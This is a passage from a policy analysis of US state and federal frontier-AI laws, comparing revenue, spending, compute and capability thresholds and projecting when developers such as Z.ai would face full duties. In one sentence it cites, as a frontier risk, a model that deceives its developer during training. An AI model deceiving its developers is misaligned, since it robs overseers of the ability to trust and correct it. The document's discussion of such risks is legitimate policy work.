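A more useful count for the law would include only cases in which the revenue test alone would have exempted a developer from the full duties. The developer would need both low revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Eight of the 12 low-revenue entries probably had no such model: those for OpenAI, Anthropic before 2025, DeepSeek before 2026, Moonshot in 2025 and Z.ai. Grok 3 exceeded the threshold, but the affiliate rule would have covered xAI. Claude Opus 4 may have exceeded it, since Epoch AI thinks its training took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The amount of compute used to train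 DeepSeek's and Moonshot's 2026 models is unknown.

So the revenue test alone might have exempted three of the 23 entries, but it would not certainly have exempted any of them. Far more often, a capable model from a low-revenue developer would have been exempt because its training used too little computing power.

### How long a growing company stays exempt

A successful company eventually outgrows the exemption. If its yearly revenue is R million dollars and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is R × g^t. Setting this equal to 500 and solving for t gives

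t = ln(500/R) / ln(g)

Under the calendar-year rule, duties could begin in the year of the original revenue figure plus t (rounded up to a whole number) plus one.

Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI says its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling (g = 2), the formula gives ln(4.76)/ln(2) = 2.25 years. Revenue would be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and the heavier duties could start in January 2029.

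Newer results give much earlier dates. Z.ai's revenue grew by 131.9% in 2025, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), which uses another of the company's names. In the first half of 2026, revenue was five times as high as a year earlier. Analysts expect 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) for all of 2026, according to The Standard. That would be nearly seven times the 2025 figure.

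| Growth rate | g | Years from 2025 to $500 million | Revenue passes in | Duties could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, as since 2022 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2028 | January 2029 |
| Growth during 2025 | 2.3 | 1.86 | 2027 | January 2028 |
| First half of 2026 | 5.0 | 0.97 | 2026 | January 2027 |
| Analysts' forecast for 2026 | 6.9 | 0.81 | 2026 | January 2027 |

Z.ai published its half-year results weeks after CAISI's July 2026 assessment, but the growth rates in the two documents give dates two years apart. The earlier rate failed because it was measured before Z.ai's business changed, when most sales came from large models installed for individual clients. *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows that sales of online access to Z.ai's models rose 28-fold, from 29 million yuan to 825 million. Sales of the installed models fell by more than half.

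Five-fold growth would bring Z.ai's revenue to $525 million, barely above the threshold, so a small change in the exchange rate could mean the company crosses it a year later. Z.ai's monthly sales since June make it much more likely to cross in 2026 than that calculation suggests.

Anthropic's revenue was at most $87 million in 2023 and grew about 4.5-fold in 2024. From those two numbers, the formula correctly predicts that Anthropic's revenue passes $500 million in 2025 and that its duties start in January 2026. Using the growth in Futurum Group's run rates for 2024 instead would put the start of duties a year too early.

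### Months of lag and years of exemption

The exemption has usually lasted longer than the three to five months between a leading model and the first open-weight model to match its general ability. OpenAI would have been exempt for nine and a half months after it released GPT-4, and Anthropic for almost 22 months after Claude 3 Opus. Z.ai's exempt period, from GLM-5.2 to January 2027, is six and a half months.

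Z.ai's cyber model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind Mythos Preview in being able to build complete attacks. If Z.ai's revenue passes $500 million in 2026, heavier duties could begin on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, about four and a half months after it announced GLM-5.3. Had its revenue only kept doubling, the wait would have been more than two years. A developer can release several versions of a model in that time. Z.ai released six main versions in about 11 months, and the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 32 to 60, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

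Developers would meet a lower revenue threshold sooner. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would have narrowly exceeded the $100 million threshold in the earlier version of SB 53, so Z.ai would have met the revenue condition from 1 January 2026, before it released GLM-5.

These dates for Z.ai depend on several assumptions:

- California, New York or Illinois can enforce its law against a company in Beijing. If they can't, the dates have no practical effect.
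- Z.ai trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise it isn't a frontier developer, however much it earns.
- No affiliate adds revenue. A controlling shareholder with large sales would bring the date forward.
- Growth stays constant, except in the last row of the table, which uses a forecast for a single year.
- The law counts the same revenue as Z.ai's accounts and converts it to dollars at about the rate Z.ai used.
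- The threshold stays at $500 million.

Of the assumptions about the law itself, the one about compute is the most likely to delay the date. Training GLM-5 took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Z.ai's training compute grew at that rate from February 2026, it would pass the threshold in about 1.6 years (ln(14)/ln(5)), in autumn 2027. By then Z.ai's revenue would probably have been above $500 million for a full calendar year. In that case, the company would go directly from no duties to the full duties, and the revenue test would never have affected it.

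The formula gives very different results for companies that sell little. One with $10 million in revenue that doubles every year needs nearly six years to reach $500 million. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so R is zero and no growth rate brings it to the threshold. Laboratories like this stay exempt until they start selling something or run out of money.

### A rough number for 2027

The parts combine in a simple product:

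exempt frontier models = new models above 10^26 FLOP × share from developers with low revenue

In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of models above the compute threshold rises by 50 during 2027, from 30 to 80. The share of these new models that would be exempt is much harder to estimate. The base rate of 35% to 52% is too high, because it includes many models far below the compute threshold and because Z.ai, and perhaps Moonshot and DeepSeek, will have passed $500 million in revenue by the end of 2026. A share of 2% to 10% seems more reasonable, which would mean one to five exempt models. If the number of very large training runs stays as far below the projection as the public record suggests, there could be no new exempt models in 2027.

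The same scenario adds 155 models in 2028 and 2029 combined. With the training run itself costing around $100 million or less by then, low-revenue developers might plausibly train a fifth of these models, or about 30. This estimate is much more speculative because it depends on whether investors are willing to keep funding such companies.

Reflection AI may be the first to approach the threshold. At the rate assumed earlier for a B200, the chip-hours it reported for training Beam amount to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If Reflection increased its computing fivefold a year, as the leading developers do, its next large model could exceed 10^26 FLOP during 2027. Reflection is an American company that publishes its weights, so the state laws could apply to it. If its sales in 2026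 were below $500 million, it would have only the light duties for that model.

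## How other legal thresholds would sort the same developers

If Reflection AI trains a frontier model while its sales are below $500 million, it will have only light duties under the states' revenue test. It could be treated differently under a law based on its spending, its computing or its model's abilities, and American lawmakers and researchers have proposed all three.

### The case for revenue

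Appenzeller and Perault, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, argue that revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a model. Suppose one company spends $40 million pre-training a model and another spends $10 million fine-tuning it. It is unclear whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. The cost is even harder to determine if a developer merges several models, or distils a teacher model whose training cost it doesn't know.

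They also argue that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, and that it has large sales only once people are buying its product. A new entrant can therefore launch its first models before the heavier rules apply. A test based on training would affect the entrant much earlier, because it has to train a good model to compete.

Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would cover many start-ups. They think a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold would probably still separate start-ups from large companies. But the Texas threshold would have excluded Anthropic, which has some of the best models, because its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion.

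The argument about new entrants is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on revenue being an indicator of danger. Ability to pay is a weaker reason, since Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion without any sales.

The commentary *More on SB 53* accepts that exempting small firms is practical but calls it inconsistent with the law's purpose, since a model doesn't become safer "because a lean startup trained it". It also warns of a cliff effect, in which companies hold back growth to stay under a threshold, as French firms do to avoid the rules that begin at 50 employees. That seems unlikely here, because a laboratory that turned away customers to avoid writing a safety framework would lose far more than it saved. A more realistic worry is that a large company could pay a small exempt one to do its training.

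Governor Newsom had received advice against this kind of test from a group of academics whose guidance he sought after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called tests of developer size "generally undesirable". They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and noted that such tests also cover big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. They recommended choosing a threshold to suit the law's purpose, such as revenue or head count to protect start-ups, or safety test results to prevent misuse.

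SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, has both purposes. Its compute threshold serves as an easy first filter, the use Bommasani and colleagues thought suited compute best. They wanted closer scrutiny of developers above the threshold, but the law sorts those developers by revenue instead.

### Spending instead of sales

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also would regulate companies rather than individual models, but they would select the companies by spending. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

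This avoids the puzzle of the $10 million and $50 million models, because a company only has to add up its own spending for the year. Including planned spending also removes the delay in California's rule, so a start-up that raised $5 billion for a training programme would be covered before the work began.

A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

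They prefer rules for whole companies because some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief could steal a training method, or an insider could sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. A company might also own a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could do what neither could alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are most troubled by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. A spending test would miss the developers of those models, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. A second set of company rules might work if there were only a few such developers, but if there were many, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using powerful models. Those limits would threaten personal liberty and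 could fail without international cooperation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the biggest spenders would need special rules even then, because new kinds of risk, such as a model that deceives its developer during training, should appear at the frontier first. This is a good reason to regulate the biggest spenders, but not to exempt everyone else. Their argument was also about a possible future. Thirteen months later, Z.ai published a model that could build complete cyberattacks.

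### Spending tests in the federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to their idea. Its middle tier covers developers that spend $1 billion on AI over 36 months, an average of $333 million a year, and have more than $50 million in revenue. According to the U.S. House text, officials would check the totals on the first of every month, so a company that passed the threshold in March would count as large in April and have 90 days to publish its framework. Spending on security and safety evaluation also counts toward the total, which slightly penalises a careful company near the threshold.

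Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it would fall outside the middle tier, but it would still have some duties if it had a frontier model. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that every frontier developer would have to publish risk assessments when it released a model, which California requires only of large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that its developer used only internally. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

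King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to licensed outside organisations instead of setting them in law.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes dropping the revenue condition and covering any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would inspect all of these developers from the start.

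For now the $100 million spending condition adds little, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than that. Once cheaper computing brings the cost below that amount, perhaps in 2029, the condition would begin to exempt developers that trained one frontier model and little else.

### The fight over 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models and that rich companies could absorb the costs more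 easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

The factor of 100 may be too high, since the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Sacks is right that the threshold would cover start-ups. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the October price, and Reflection's Beam probably used more compute than that. A revenue or spending condition would exempt most of these companies, but neither article mentions one.

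Even this lower threshold would miss some of the strongest models from low-revenue developers. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 all took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't separate the dangerous models from the rest. GLM-5 and the Swiss model Apertus took almost the same amount of computing to train, but only GLM-5 became the basis of a model that can build cyberattacks.

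Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended its contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said within days that it would revise the draft.

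Both complaints can be true. A law can cover many developers and require little of each. A start-up that expects to grow might prefer that to a narrow law that would require expensive audits once it grew enough to be covered.

The federal government has reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new models. The exemption depends on the developer's nationality and how it releases the model, so it would treat Amazon and a start-up alike.

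### Testing the model itself

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. Two equally capable models would then face the same rules, however their developers had trained them. European law already takes this approach in part, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change the FLOP figure as methods improve.

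Any such test comes too late to require safeguards against theft during training. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate beforehand how much computing power training will take, but can measure a model's abilities only after training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings heavy duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Government testers would reduce that problem, but only for models they can access. They could download GLM-5.3, but would need legal authority or the company's permission to test anything Safe Superintelligence has built.

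A capability test is more practical for cyberattacks than for biological dangers. The British and American institutes already run the same simulated cyberattacks on many models, so a law could refer to the results of such a test. There is no equally good measure for biology yet.

The one-year limit that *Frontier AI Auditing* uses to define frontier AI is a moving line. In effect, a system is covered if

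its score today ≥ the best score of any system a year ago

The threshold rises without any action by lawmakers. If progress stopped for a year, it would cover only systems as capable as the best, and if progress sped up, it would cover many more. Brundage and the other contributors acknowledge these problems and concede that proxies such as computing, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

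A moving threshold works better for general ability than for dangers that stay the same. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was well above the threshold on release in April 2026. By December it was below, because it scores lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released more than a year earlier. Anyone can still download Kimi K2.6, and it is as capable as it was in April. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using several thresholds, any of which would be enough for coverage, with one for general ability and others for particular dangers.

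### Five developers under seven tests

The next table applies each test to five developers as of early December 2026. It does not account for whether a court could enforce the result abroad. The fine-tuner is a hypothetical ten-person firm with $3 million in revenue that trains GLM-5.3 on a billion tokens of specialist text. The last column shows the smallest commitment, at October chip prices, that could bring a developer under the test.

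| Test, applied alone | Z.ai | Safe Superintelligence | Fine-tuner | Apertus team | Amazon | Smallest commitment covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 million revenue last year | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | $500 million in sales |
| Over $1 billion AI spending in a year | Probably not yet | Unknown | No | No | Yes | $1 billion budget |
| FRONTIER Act's two money conditions, middle tier | Probably | No | No | No | Yes | $1 billion over three years |
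| Over 10^26 FLOP | Probably not | Unknown | No | No | Unknown | $190 million run |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Close to the line | Unknown | No | No | Probably | $19 million run |
| No more than a year behind the best | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | $500 fine-tuning job |
| Can build complete cyberattacks | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Very unlikely | Needs testing | $500 fine-tuning job |

Whether Z.ai reaches a $1 billion spending threshold depends on the period over which a law counts spending. It spent $317 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, so it would have to spend more than twice as much in the second half to reach $1 billion for the year. Over 36 months it has probably passed $1 billion already, since press reports on its stock market listing put its research spending at about $300 million in 2024 and $220 million in the first half of 2025.

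The Apertus entry for revenue is unclear because ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind the model, has a budget of well over a billion francs a year, mostly public money. Lawmakers would have to specify whether that budget counts as revenue. A government project with more computing power could be classified quite differently. South Korea's planned joint company, for example, would meet the $1 billion spending test and could exceed 10^26 FLOP while having almost no sales.

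Both thresholds based on ability cover Z.ai and the fine-tuner, even though the fine-tuner did almost nothing to create those abilities. The fine-tuner's burden would depend on what the law required. Ten attempts at the British institute's main simulated attack would cost about $460 in model use, at GLM-5.2's rate of $46 per attempt. But for its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million, a third of the fine-tuner's annual revenue.

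### Joining the conditions

Most American laws and proposals cover a developer only if it meets all of their conditions. Z.ai probably meets the FRONTIER Act's financial conditions, but the act applies them only to developers that have also used more than 10^26 FLOP, so Z.ai would probably have no duties under it.

Joining conditions with "or" widens a law instead. Suppose California kept its compute threshold and applied the full duties to frontier developers with either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The invented company in the first section, with $200 million in sales and $1.5 billion in spending, would have the full duties. So would Safe Superintelligence, if it had trained a frontier model and met the spending threshold. The fine-tuner and the Apertus team would still not have them.

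Z.ai would remain outside too, unless the law had a second way in that didn't depend on computing:

covered = (over 10^26 FLOP and enough revenue or spending) or (dangerous ability in a government test)

The second part could apply only to developers whose own work had raised the model's score. Small firms that adapt models for customer service would then have no new duties, but one that trained a model specifically for hacking would. Regulators would have to compare each modified model with its original, which is possible for open-weight models but takes staff and time.

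### How long a warning lasts

People who favour covering only the largest companies can reply that these gaps matter less than they seem, because the developers that invest the most usually reach a new capability first. If those developers have to test for dangers and report them, everyone else gets a warning before smaller developers catch up.

Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders this kind of warning, but it lasted only about four months, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

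Four months is very little time for a legislature to act. California's large developers report on the risks of internal use every three months by default, so a report could arrive with only a month left. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use that power to extend the rules to the developers catching up.

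An emergency order under the bill would be faster, but it would apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP and couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The warning also depends on whether the first developer to encounter the danger must report its risk assessments, and the state laws would not require Safe Superintelligence to do so. Even a prompt warning is most useful when someone can act on it within months under existing law, which is easier for software flaws than for biological risks.

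### Protection that does not depend on the developer

Some measures work regardless of who trained a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, "massive societal investment" in making critical infrastructure more resilient would be amply justified. For a water company or hospital, this could mean replacing outdated software, separating control systems from the internet and paying someone to watch the network for intruders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect defenders to need the best AI models for some of this work.

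The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that such work would help, because the networks that testers judged it able to attack were weakly defended. Better defences would protect against Chinese open-weight models, stolen American models and human hackers. But they are expensive, and the organisations that most need them often have the least money, so governments would probably have to pay for much of the work.

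Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. This makes the material harder to get, whichever AI model someone used for advice, but it works only if most suppliers take part.

People other than developers can also report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that officials aren't overwhelmed. A hospital could then report an attack that used a fine-tuned model even if nobody knew who had made it.

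*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. The European Union's new liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software as well as physical products. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The rules have no revenue threshold, but they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a firm with $3 million in revenue much less than it deters Amazon, because the smaller firm could not pay for $1 billion in damage.
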